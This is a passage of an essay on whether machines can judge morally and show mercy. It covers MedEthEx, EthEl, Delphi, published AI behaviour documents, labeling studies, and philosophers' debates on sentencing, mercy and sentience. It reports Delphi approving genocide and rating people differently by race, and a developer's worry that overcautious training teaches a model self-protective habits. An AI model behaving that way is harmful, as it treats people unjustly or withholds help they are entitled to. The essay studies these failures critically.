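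MedEthEx learned four sets of conditions, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable. Each set specifies a minimum difference between the two actions on each duty. Two of the sets recommend trying again if it is behind by no more than 2 on autonomy and ahead by at least 1 on avoiding harm or at least 3 on benefit. Under these conditions, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or the loss of a large benefit.

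A small change to the antibiotic case shows how the principle works. Suppose the patient refuses because of a false rumor rather than his faith. The infection is just as deadly, and the only score that changes is the autonomy score for accepting his refusal, which falls from +2 to +1. Trying again to persuade him is behind on autonomy by 2 instead of 3, so the program now recommends it.

The program could not reach these answers by giving each of the three duties a fixed weight and adding up the points. When only moderate harm is at stake and the refusal is not fully autonomous, harm counts 2 points for trying again and autonomy counts 2 points against. The program tries again, so a point of harm would have to weigh more than a point of autonomy. But then the 4 points of harm in the antibiotic case would outweigh the 3 points of autonomy, and the program would try again with the religious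 patient too. A fully autonomous refusal works more like a veto, however much harm will follow.

The program accepts the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and presses the patient in 7. According to Anderson and Anderson, its answers in the 14 cases it had not seen agreed with the consensus of ethicists, and nobody had stated the principle explicitly before. Fourteen cases is a small test, the cases differ only in their scores, and anyone who knew the principle could work out the answers by hand. It is more interesting that the program found the principle from four verdicts.

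MedEthEx also avoids one doubt about moral competence, because it uses only the considerations that justify its answer, and never the patient's name or race. But it has very little moral sensitivity of its own. It scores the user's answers to its questions, so the user has to notice that a man's resignation about his face may come from depression. If she takes it for a considered choice, the program will apply the same principle and recommend leaving him alone.

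Anderson and colleagues also say that the system can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree about the cases. They left justice for later work, partly to see whether bioethicists would agree about it. John's case would be harder because philosophers don't even agree on whether a judge may give him less than he deserves.

### From advice to action

The same researchers then used the principle in EthEl, a prototype that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. Unlike MedEthEx, which leaves the decision to a person, EthEl acts by itself. If a patient ignores its reminders, it has to decide when to stop respecting the refusal and notify an overseer, usually a doctor.

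For each dose, the overseer enters the time it is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. She also enters the medicine's greatest benefit and the hours until it would be lost. Anderson and Anderson describe how EthEl uses these figures to raise the scores for harm and benefit as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding is preferable to waiting under its principle. If he still doesn't take the dose, the scores keep changing until notifying the overseer is preferable to leaving him alone. EthEl might therefore call within hours about a missed dose of heart medicine, but never about a missed vitamin pill.

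This is a sensible way to make strictness depend on what is at stake. But the listed inputs are all about the medicine, not the patient's reasons for refusing it. In MedEthEx, whether the refusal was fully autonomous could decide the case. EthEl seems unable to distinguish a patient who refuses his pills on principle from one who has forgotten what they are for. The overseer can tell them apart once EthEl calls her, but by then EthEl has already overridden the first patient's wish to be left alone.

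Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give a later robot six possible actions, including reminding, warning and notifying, and score each on seven duties. In their example, a warning lowers respect for autonomy by 1 point and a notification lowers it by 2, while a reminder doesn't lower it. The robot can therefore choose a milder intrusion before a more serious one, which is closer to choosing a degree of severity than MedEthEx's yes or no. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report putting the approach into both a simulated robot and a real one.

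*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) presents an algorithm that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in hospitals, whereas MedEthEx handled only refusals of treatment. This broader coverage helps doctors facing other dilemmas, but it also includes areas where experts agree less.

### Facts that change sides

Some philosophers doubt that morality has principles for a machine to learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. According to the same entry, Aristotle has a claim to be the forefather of particularism because he held that moral generalizations are true only for the most part and that judgment depends on perception. His account of equity, which deals with cases that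 no general statute fits, reflects the same thinking.

The same fact can count for leniency in one case and against it in another, which makes it hard for a machine to learn when to be lenient. Suppose John knew the grocer well. If the grocer had often let him pay later, the friendship makes the theft look more like a loan that John was too ashamed to ask for. If John used the friendship to learn when the shop would be empty, the friendship makes the theft worse. A program that had learned to subtract two weeks from a sentence for friendship would get the second case wrong.

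A generalist can try to repair a moral principle by adding exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses the example of killing an aggressor to save one's own life. The generalist can say that the correct principle was always that killing is wrong except in self-defense. Particularists reply that the features of the case determine whether the act is right, even when a principle happens to give the same answer. They also expect the list of exceptions to keep growing.

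MedEthEx seems safe from this challenge in one respect. Its conditions set only minimum values, so raising an option's score on any duty can never turn the program against that option. But the challenge still applies at an earlier step, when the user converts facts into scores. A patient's religious belief suggests that his refusal of treatment is autonomous if he has held the belief for forty years, but suggests the opposite if he adopted it last week under pressure from his brother.

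Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks that moral questions have right answers but that nobody needs principles to find them. When critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. These are programs made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are right. Today's large models are neural networks too. So particularism, if true, counts against top-down designs but not obviously against bottom-up ones.

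The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013). He trained a small network on 59 cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with various motives and consequences, and tested it on 267 more. He gave the network no moral rules. It received each case one phrase at a time and classified the act as permissible or impermissible.

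In some of the cases, a person frees herself from a burden that someone has forced on her. Guarini had in mind a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect a person to a sick violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. In his training cases, it is permissible to let someone die to escape such a burden, but not to kill for that purpose. The network then classified all 33 new cases of letting die as permissible and all 33 new killings as impermissible.

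Guarini tested whether freedom from a burden counts in favor of an act in some cases and not in others. He replaced the act with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and became free. The network's answer was "permissible". When he entered a killing with no motive or consequence, which the network had never seen by itself in training, the answer was "impermissible". He concludes that freedom counts in favor of an act in every case, that killing counts against it, and that killing outweighs freedom when they occur together.

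A particularist could say that killing to be free counts as a single whole, however its parts affect other cases. Guarini answers by looking at how the network represents the cases internally. Adding a killing tends to move a case towards the impermissible ones, and adding self-defense tends to move it the other way. This pattern would be hard to explain if each combination were an indivisible whole. He raised similar doubts about Dancy's suggestion in an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*.

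Guarini still concedes something to particularists. In his view, a consideration can always count in the same direction even though its strength varies with the circumstances. For example, killing counts against an act both when a robber kills bank tellers and when a country kills in self-defense. Detailed planning makes the robber's killing worse, but planning may make the country's killing less bad because it keeps the killing within the laws of war. Guarini grants that intuitions about this differ.

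On this account, people could write the principle down if the circumstances that change a fact's effect are few enough to list and use in reasoning. If there are too many, a network might still learn the pattern if it sees enough cases. We can't tell from Guarini's network which is true of morality. It had only a few phrases to combine, and it may have found regular contributions because whoever chose the training verdicts judged the cases that way.

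### Learning from more than a million judgments

Delphi was an attempt to do this on a much larger scale. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, released it in 2021 with the preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They further trained an existing language model on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgments of everyday situations, collected from several earlier datasets. When a user typed in an action, Delphi answered with a short verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

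Delphi handled some changes of circumstance well. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. No one had written a rule about bears and children, and keyword rules tend to miss differences like the one between saving and pleasing. In the first version of the preprint, human reviewers accepted about 92% of Delphi's answers on test cases, compared with about 52% for GPT-3, a leading general language model of the time, when it was given no examples. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so both figures are out of date.

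The public soon found cases that the test had not covered. Users got Delphi to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. Delphi also rated a white man walking towards you at night as okay but a black man doing the same as concerning. This fails the simplest test of moral competence, that John's sentence should not change if his name were James. It is also unjust in the plain sense, because it treats like cases differently. The genocide answer suggests that Delphi had learned to give weight to pleasant phrases without learning when they are irrelevant. An average of 92% can hide such mistakes if the test cases seldom contain the phrases that cause them.

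The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), makes more modest claims about what the system learned. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a model that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States, and they acknowledge Delphi's pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures. They also argue for hybrid systems that combine learning from judgments with explicit principles. They draw on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people should test principles against their judgments of cases and revise either when the two conflict. Anderson and colleagues had built MedEthEx on the same idea.

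### Principles that ask for judgment

Companies that build large models have moved towards a hybrid of their own, in which they describe in ordinary language how a model should behave and use that document in training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. The company says Claude helps produce training material from the document by writing example conversations and answers that fit it, and by ranking possible answers by how well they fit.

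In its constitution, Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Aristotle made this point about legislators, and Anthropic similarly relies mainly on judgment, explaining its reasons so that the model can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. It also keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties.

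Anthropic also gives a reason based on how models learn. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. Anthropic worries that the model will learn the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If this is right, needless strictness in one area could spread to others. The concern is plausible, but the constitution presents it as a reason for the policy, not as an experimental result.

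OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, ranks its instructions by authority. The rules at the top bind the model whatever developers and users ask for. Below them are defaults that developers or users can change, and the model has to interpret these in light of their purpose. In an example from the first version, the model should refuse a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting but answer a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for, even though much of the information is the same.

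The user might be lying about the shop. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining a thousand different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. If the possible harm is catastrophic, the model should refuse even if only one of the thousand means harm. If the harm is slight and the information useful, it should help even if many of them have bad motives. A judge sentences one person at a time, but the exercise somewhat resembles her duty to treat like cases alike, since the model has to give an answer it could repeat to everyone who presents the same facts.

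It also has the same drawback, because the honest shopkeeper gets an answer that depends partly on how many other people lie. This is close to what Susienka objects to when she asks not to be judged by "people like me". A model can reduce the problem by using the details each person gives. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this and how severe the models are in practice, since a document can only state what its writers want.

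### What the labelers were asked

All these methods depend on human judgments at some point, and the wording of the question people are asked can make the resulting system harsher. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The meal policy, for example, prohibited food high in sugar.

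The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or short texts for each code and recruited participants online. One group saw only the features and said whether each was present. If a participant found any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Another group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people judged each item in each condition, which gave 40,000 judgments per condition for each code.

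Participants found fewer violations when they judged directly whether an item broke the rule than when they judged whether it had a prohibited feature. Logically the two methods should agree, because an item breaks the rule exactly when it has a prohibited feature. The gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, people who were judging violations were also less likely to say that the feature was present.

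Judgments of facts and of violations differed most often over borderline items. They differed significantly for about 63% of the meals on which people disagreed about the facts, compared with 37.8% of all meals. A bowl of sweetened cereal leaves more room for the benefit of the doubt than an obviously sugary dessert does.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. One was that people who knew the rule might have had a better idea of the setting, so that a skirt looked short for an office but not for a party. To test this, the researchers told a third group about the setting but not the rule, and their answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations. Neither asking about compliance instead of violation nor asking for the features before the verdict made a significant difference.

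They then trained models on each kind of label and compared the results with new human judgments of violation. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell by about as much as when the researchers corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarded 50% to 95% of the data. A developer trying to build a fair model could easily focus on its design and miss a problem in the questionnaire used to collect the labels.

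It is less clear why people are more lenient when they judge whether a rule was violated. The researchers suggest that a factual mistake only describes the world wrongly, while a mistaken finding of violation may hurt somebody, so people want to be surer before they find one. This leniency isn't mercy in Tasioulas's sense, because the participants thought no one had broken the rule, so there was nothing to forgive. It may be closer to equity if they were reading the rule by its purpose, and asking whether an apartment building's rule was meant to keep out a fairly large but placid dog.

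Attention to facts may not always make people harsher. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an older experiment by Simon and Mahan, who found that jurors were less likely to convict if they had estimated, before deliberating, how probable it was that the defendant had committed the act. The two results may both be right, since trials involve long and conflicting evidence, while the invented codes involved one picture and one question. The newer study's participants also made no decisions that affected anyone's home or liberty, so the size of the gap could be quite different in a real court.

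Even so, the finding is a problem for any system that collects facts and then applies a rule to them, as MedEthEx does with its questions and scores. Suppose a court's program recorded that John took the food, left without paying and knew it wasn't his, and reported a theft because all three were true. A person deciding whether to call John a thief might consider more carefully whether he meant to come back and pay. Balagopalan and colleagues don't regard their participants' leniency as an obvious error, but they don't claim that it is always right either.

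They recommend that developers train such systems on direct judgments of violation and tell users what question the labelers answered. For a court, the cheapest direct judgments are its own past decisions, which contain any prejudices its judges had. As an alternative, they propose collecting new judgments under conditions that limit bias, which costs much more.

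## The view that machines should apply rules strictly and people should grant mercy

A court that distrusts its own past decisions could write down its penalties, have a machine apply them to everyone, and let people grant mercy when the result is too harsh. The machine would give John the one-month sentence that the rule prescribes for his theft, and an official would decide whether to shorten it.

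People have long divided the work between strict rules and mercy, and a machine would take over only the strict part. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, England extended the death penalty to more than 300 offenses, by Perry's count, and the Crown pardoned offenders for whom hanging seemed too severe. Sharanda Jones received a life sentence under federal guidelines that were already close to a computer program, and President Obama shortened it.

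### Like cases and unlike judges

Consistency matters because a sentence that depends on which judge hands it down is hard to justify to the person serving it. Tasioulas imagines an offender who realizes that the more compassionate judge in the next courtroom would have given him a far lighter sentence. Tasioulas is most troubled that something so important depends on the personality of whichever judge is sitting, which may show disrespect to the offender.

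Judges do differ this much. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges identical files on 20 offenders. In one extortion case, the sentences ran from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. But the judges were sentencing on paper and may have taken less care than they would have with a real defendant.

James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) avoided that problem in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* by studying real sentences in courts that assign cases to judges at random, so that over many cases each judge should get a similar mix of offenders. Before the federal guidelines took effect, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In the first years under the guidelines the gap was about 11%, or 3.9 months, so the stricter rules seem to have narrowed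 it.

A more famous study is weaker evidence. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random. Boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers last, and these prisoners usually succeeded less often. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that some of the drop could appear if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break. Hunger may have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the reported drop.

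Another advantage of this division of labor is that it makes mercy visible. If a judge gives John two weeks today, nobody can tell whether she thinks he deserves two weeks or thinks he deserves a month and has halved it out of mercy. If a machine had already set the sentence at a month, anyone could see the reduction, ask for the reason and check whether other hungry thieves got the same.

However, the machine needs more than a simple rule to work out what an offender deserves. Tasioulas points out that for centuries the English law of murder did not distinguish people who killed on purpose from people who killed by accident, and that royal pardons made the distinction instead. A machine applying that law would condemn both. Pardoning the person who killed by accident would be equity, though everyone called it mercy. The cruder the machine's rules, the more time the people working with it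 will spend correcting injustices, and the less need anyone may feel to improve the rules.

In Tasioulas's summary, the historian Douglas Hay argued that pardons in eighteenth-century England let the propertied class keep savage laws without provoking revolt, while also displaying its power. Tasioulas replies that pardons could not have had this effect unless people already valued mercy. That seems right, but Hay's explanation could hold even if mercy has value. A government that relied on strict machines and occasional pardons could have the same motive for leaving its penalties too high.

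### Murphy's paradox

The argument so far depends on the premise that people should grant mercy. Murphy (1986), in *Mercy and Legal Justice*, doubts that a judge should. The difficulty goes back to the medieval theologian Anselm, who wondered how God could be perfectly just and still spare the wicked.

Suppose John deserves a month in jail for theft. Justice requires a judge to give him the sentence he deserves, so if mercy means giving him less, a merciful judge is unjust and her mercy is a vice. Suppose instead that he stole because his family was hungry, which made the theft less blameworthy, and he deserved only two weeks. A judge who gives him two weeks is then being just, not merciful. Leniency therefore seems to be either what justice already requires or an injustice, and if it is an injustice, it is also unfair to a man who served a full month for the same theft.

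Murphy thinks judges should weigh everything that affects what an offender deserves, not apply rules mechanically, and should ignore the offender's race or ability to pay a bribe. But he argues that a judge who is moved by John's plight may forget that her job is to uphold a system that protects everyone, including grocers. *The Morality of Mercy* describes a stricter version of this position, whose supporters also reject pardons and ask what could be good about suspending justice. Murphy allows that a head of state might pardon someone for the good of the community, though Tasioulas would not call that mercy.

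If Murphy is right, the proposed division of labor makes little sense in a courtroom. A machine with a sufficiently refined theory of justice could do a judge's work without mercy, and a human reviewer who cut John's month out of pity would reintroduce an injustice the machine had avoided.

### Replies to the paradox

One solution is to deny that John deserves exactly a month. H. Scott Hestevold, whose view Ransome discusses, holds that an offender can deserve any of several penalties, and that a merciful judge picks a light one. If John deserves between two and six weeks, two weeks is both just and merciful. Hestevold's view suits the division of labor well, because the machine could give the range and a person could choose within it.

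Ransome objects that a judge's job is to find the single deserved penalty. Tasioulas makes the more damaging objection that mercy sometimes means no punishment at all, so the range of deserved penalties would have to reach down to zero in nearly every case. If John deserves anything from nothing to six weeks, we know very little about what he deserves.

Alwynne Smart argued that judges should be merciful only when other obligations compel them, such as the obligation not to make innocent people suffer. Claudia Card answered that leniency a judge is obliged to show isn't mercy. Smart's proposal also leaves the human reviewer less to do than it seems, because if people can list the obligations that compel leniency, as Smart begins to, they can at least tell a program to look for them.

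Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, thinks leniency comes from reading a case closely. On Ransome's account, she begins with an ancient Greek idea that retribution restores a balance, so someone has to suffer because harm has occurred. It treats Oedipus, who did not know that the man he killed was his father, like any other parricide. A judge who attends to the particular person usually finds obstacles and excuses, and begins to see the act from that person's side. Nussbaum compares this judge to the reader of a novel. Over time, the judge becomes inclined to be gentler than strict proportion requires, even with people who meant to do wrong.

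Ransome agrees that the judge should read John's case closely and with sympathy, but he objects to extra leniency once she has found the proportionate sentence. He argues that going lower upsets the balance again and is as perverse as going higher. He also thinks a judge who acts for the state should not replace its standard with her own feelings. This is a good objection if there is one proportionate sentence to find, but it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Nussbaum that a careful reader will come to doubt the retributive standard itself.

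Her account raises a problem for using strict machines, whether or not Ransome is right about judges. If mercy comes from reading the case, an official who receives only "theft, first offense, one month" has no basis for granting it. The official would need John's whole file and the time to read it, so the machine would save her very little work.

Tasioulas argues that a closer look at a case can justify lowering a sentence but never raising it, because offenders are entitled to rely on penalties announced in advance. Exceeding the announced penalty breaks faith with the offender in a way that a lighter sentence doesn't. This suggests that if a court divides sentencing between machines and people, people should be allowed to reduce the machine's sentence but not increase it.

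His own reply to Murphy is that mercy is a separate value, which can conflict with justice and sometimes outweigh it. He thinks the main point of punishment is to tell the wrongdoer, forcefully, that he did wrong. The full deserved penalty can be more than this requires, given what else has happened in his life. Tasioulas describes four grounds for mercy:

- an upbringing so deprived that it was hard to become a law-abiding person
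- circumstances that made it unusually hard to obey the law on this occasion
- a grave misfortune that the sentence would make cruelly worse, as for a father whose family died in a fire after he broke the law by not fitting a smoke detector
- sincere repentance, with a real change of character and an effort to make amends

John's lost job and hungry family come under the second. He is still to blame, because people should resist that kind of pressure, but most people never face it. Tasioulas adds that when such a ground is strong enough, the judge has a duty to be merciful, because only another duty could justify departing from her duty to be just.

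This is the best reply for anyone who wants to keep mercy in court, but it doesn't clearly favor leaving mercy to people. If the grounds for mercy recur and create duties, a legislature can write rules about them, as Tasioulas suggests for cases where justice and mercy are evenly matched. A machine could apply those rules too. Some grounds would be hard to handle this way. To decide whether John is truly sorry, a judge has to trust someone who has strong reasons to deceive her, and Tasioulas thinks she acts partly on hope. A program could take the same risk at a fixed rate, but somebody would have to choose the rate and answer for it.

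Tasioulas also denies that John has a right to mercy, though he thinks John may have a right to present a case for it. So a court that used strict machines would at least have to let John put his case to someone with the power to act on it.

Those people will differ, as judges do. Tasioulas's partial answer is that an offender who misses out on mercy is no worse off than he would be in a system that had none. This answer works particularly well here, because if reviewers can only reduce sentences, even the harshest leaves John with the same month as everyone else. John could still complain that his liberty depends on which reviewer gets his file, and Tasioulas doesn't claim that his answer removes this complaint.

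Ransome moves mercy out of the law and defends it as a virtue in private life, typically towards people who have carelessly brought suffering on themselves and harmed nobody else. If John had gambled away his wages and gone hungry without stealing, a neighbor who fed him would be showing this kind of mercy. In court, Ransome thinks, any leniency worth praising is equity. On his view, then, a judge, human or not, must be able to tell when the rule fits the case badly, which gives no support to pairing a strict machine with a merciful supervisor.

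Steiker (2010), in *Criminalization and the Criminal Process*, gives a more practical reason for leniency. She argues that the usual theories of punishment lead to too much of it, partly because of how the police treat poor and minority communities and partly because of biases in human thinking. She would therefore give officials more discretion to decline to punish. If she is right, a machine that applies the rules strictly will produce consistently excessive sentences, and a human reviewer who grants mercy only in rare cases will leave most of them unchanged.

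The political philosopher Malcolm Bull wants developers to program super-intelligent machines to be merciful. In The Irish Times' *Why humans need mercy more than justice to survive*, he says that justice works badly without some principle that softens its rules, and that people could one day be at the mercy of such a machine. Leaving mercy to people assumes they will keep the power to overrule the machine. That is a fair assumption for a sentencing program but a much riskier one for a super-intelligent machine.

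### Soldiers without fear or pity

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar argument about war, based on emotion. He held that armed robots could respect the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it needn't shoot first at someone who might be dangerous. It also won't become angry or frustrated as a battle goes badly. If a family misreads the sign at a checkpoint and fails to slow down, a frightened soldier may fire at their car, whereas a robot could wait and risk being blown up.

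Human Rights Watch (2012) replied that fully autonomous weapons "could not show human compassion for their victims". It regards compassion, alongside the law, as a check on killing civilians, and it warned that autocrats could turn such weapons on their own people. The group's lead author on a later report wrote for the World Economic Forum (2016) that empathy lets people feel the weight of harming someone. In another report, quoted by Common Dreams, the group said that objections based on human dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

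The two sides are partly answering different questions. Arkin asks whether robots or human soldiers will break the law less often, while Human Rights Watch also cares about restraint that the law doesn't require. George Orwell wrote that during the Spanish Civil War he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, so a robot that followed the laws of war perfectly could still have shot him.

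A soldier's emotions can make him shoot in panic, but they can also make him hold his fire. Neither argument establishes how often each happens, so we can't tell from them whether removing emotion would save lives. But some of what Arkin wants doesn't depend on removing it. A person who operates an armed vehicle from a distant base is also safe from the car at the checkpoint, and can still feel pity for the people in it.

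Dividing the work between machines and people is harder in war because there is so little time. A person can spare Orwell's half-dressed soldier only if they are watching in the second or two before the robot fires. John's reviewer can think for a week, and if she changes her mind after John has gone to jail, she can still release him.

### Who notices the case

Even a reviewer with a week to spare can't help John if she never hears of him. In *Punishment, Forgiveness, and Mercy* (2026), an essay first presented in 2018, Murphy came to think that mercy and justice need not conflict if the people who punish have the right character. They need humility, which he divides into attention to other people, awareness of one's own luck, and empathy. His example of attention is King Lear, who notices the homeless poor of his kingdom only when he is out in the storm himself. If a machine handles all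 the ordinary cases, a reviewer could likewise fail to notice the exceptional ones unless something brings them to her.

Offenders could be allowed to ask for mercy. This respects John's right to make a case for it, but the people who most need mercy may be the least able to ask. John might be too ashamed to tell a court that his children were hungry, or might not know that it matters.

The machine could also pick out cases for review, but for that it would need more than the facts the rule depends on, which are what John took and that he didn't pay. It would need enough moral sensitivity to recognize that his lost wages bear on why he took it. A fixed list of warning signs would miss anything its writers had not foreseen. If the machine becomes very good at picking out these cases, the argument for keeping it strict gets weaker, since it can already recognize most of what a merciful judge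 would respond to.

Picking out cases is still easier than deciding them, because a mistaken referral only wastes the reviewer's time. Suppose a court handles 10,000 thefts a year and 100 of them deserve mercy. A machine that refers 90% of those, and wrongly refers 5% of the rest, sends the reviewer 585 files. Only 90 of them deserve mercy, and the reviewer never sees the other ten cases that do. Checking a random 200 of the 10,000 files would help the court estimate how many cases the machine misses, but it couldn't replace the referrals, because on average it would find only two cases that deserve mercy.

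It is also unclear who should teach the machine what to look for. In *Two Puzzles About Mercy*, Markosian (2013) observes that some people see obvious mercy in examples that others think are clearly not mercy. A machine trained on one group's choices would refer to people the cases which that group found moving.

The machine would also have to report unwelcome facts. Ransome takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *Lord Jim*, in which Jim, the leader of a remote community, lets a starving pirate named Brown go free without asking about his past. Brown then murders several of Jim's people. If a machine sent the reviewer only the sad parts of a file, the reviewer could make the same mistake.

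The reviewer's attention is the other weak point, because most of the files she sees will need no change. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners search baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that people caught many such misses when they could correct their last answer, so haste was part of the problem. Reading a court file is slower than searching a picture, and the effect may differ considerably in size, but a reviewer with thousands of files would also have good reason to hurry.

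Help from a machine can also make people less watchful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Volunteers who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without it. They missed events it failed to announce, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. A reviewer who trusts the machine to find the hungry thieves may stop looking for them in the files it doesn't refer.

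But discretion doesn't always fade. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received scores predicting whether offenders would commit further crimes. The scores influenced sentences, but the judges stayed lenient to young defendants with high scores, and seemed to use the scores less over time. These judges decided the sentences themselves, with the score as advice. A reviewer who receives a finished sentence is in a weaker position, because she has to find a reason to change it. A court could make her position more like theirs by giving her few enough cases to read properly, and by having her decide on a sentence for John before she sees the machine's sentence of a month.

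## Whether understanding cruelty requires feeling

A machine that refers cases to a reviewer, or passes sentence itself, has to recognize when a punishment would be cruel. Anderson and Anderson think developers could train a machine without emotions to take suffering into account. Others doubt that anything could understand suffering without having felt it. If they are right, a machine might recognize as reliably as any judge when a year in prison would be cruel, yet not understand the suffering it would cause.

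### The argument from sentience

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a being that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without being sad. Véliz imagines that zombies would give to charity, break promises and hit people just as humans do, but with no empathy beforehand and no guilt afterwards. She thinks algorithms already resemble zombies in some respects, since algorithms help decide who gets hired or jailed and nothing suggests that they feel.

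Véliz defines a moral agent as someone who can be responsible for her actions and deserve praise or blame for them. Such a person acts for moral reasons. If she steps off a man's foot because it hurts him, his pain is her reason. Véliz argues that his pain can be a reason only for someone who cares about it, and that nobody can care about pain without knowing what it feels like. A zombie might lift its foot when he asked, but it's doubtful that his pain would be the reason. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry heavy groceries is following an instruction, because it doesn't know how aching arms feel. Values are "items on a list" for a machine without feelings, she says, perhaps each with a numerical weight. This is a fair description of MedEthEx, which scores each duty.

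Véliz's condition doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labor and want to help her. So John's judge need not have gone hungry or been to jail, which makes the condition much easier to meet than role-reversibility. But a machine without feelings can't meet it, even if it has read many prison memoirs. Véliz rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents because she thinks only a sentient being can identify moral problems and respond to them adequately.

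Véliz claims that one must have felt pain to understand what cruelty does to people, and must have feelings to act on this understanding. The first claim is hard to assess because so much of what people know about suffering is secondhand. A judge who has never been in prison can read that prisoners sleep badly, lose touch with their children and count the days. A machine can learn this too, and can rank punishments by how much people dread them, but it would still not know what dread is like. Véliz has to show that this missing knowledge would affect its judgments.

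In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer studied a small group of people born unable to feel pain. When the patients read about painful situations, they rated the pain about as highly as other people did, and they could usually recognize pain in a face. But they gave lower ratings to videos of injuries that didn't show how the victim reacted. They seem to have learned from other people what hurts, and to have done worse without a reaction to guide them.

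This suggests that a person can know a good deal about pain without having felt it. But the patients could still feel sad, frightened or lonely, so Véliz could say they understood pain by analogy with other bad feelings. A machine that feels nothing has no such feelings to compare pain with.

The claim about motivation comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that people need some desire or feeling, as well as beliefs, to move them to act. Machines plainly do things without feelings, but Véliz denies that they do them for moral reasons. She could accept that a model shows moral competence and is lenient to John because of his hunger, and still deny that his hunger matters to the model. The disagreement is then partly about what it means to act for a reason, which no experiment on sentencing would resolve.

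Some of Véliz's examples are out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, since people can only program it one way or another. People now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers, sometimes because the user has a good point and sometimes because the user insists. Véliz could reply that an argument is just another input to a model. That may be right, but she can no longer point to an obvious difference in behavior between people and algorithms.

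She also argues that machines pursue stand-ins for morality. A program told not to make people cry would not vaccinate a child, and its programmers could never list all the exceptions it needs. This repeats the particularists' objection, which is weaker against systems that learn from cases.

Véliz also has a practical worry that if people start blaming algorithms, those who designed, bought and supervised them will escape blame and have less reason to be careful. This is a good reason to hold people responsible for John's sentence, but it would be just as good if the machine understood cruelty perfectly, since employers often have to answer for employees who knew exactly what they were doing.

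### Appearances, and the calm of the wise man

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh shares part of Véliz's concern, and has warned that robots that only follow rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous, above all as weapons. But he draws a different conclusion. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015), he argues that robots need emotional responses that are appropriate to the situation, but that these don't have to be authentic. People have to rely on appearances with one another too. If a judge tells John that she is sorry for what his family has been through, he can go by her face and voice but can't check what she feels.

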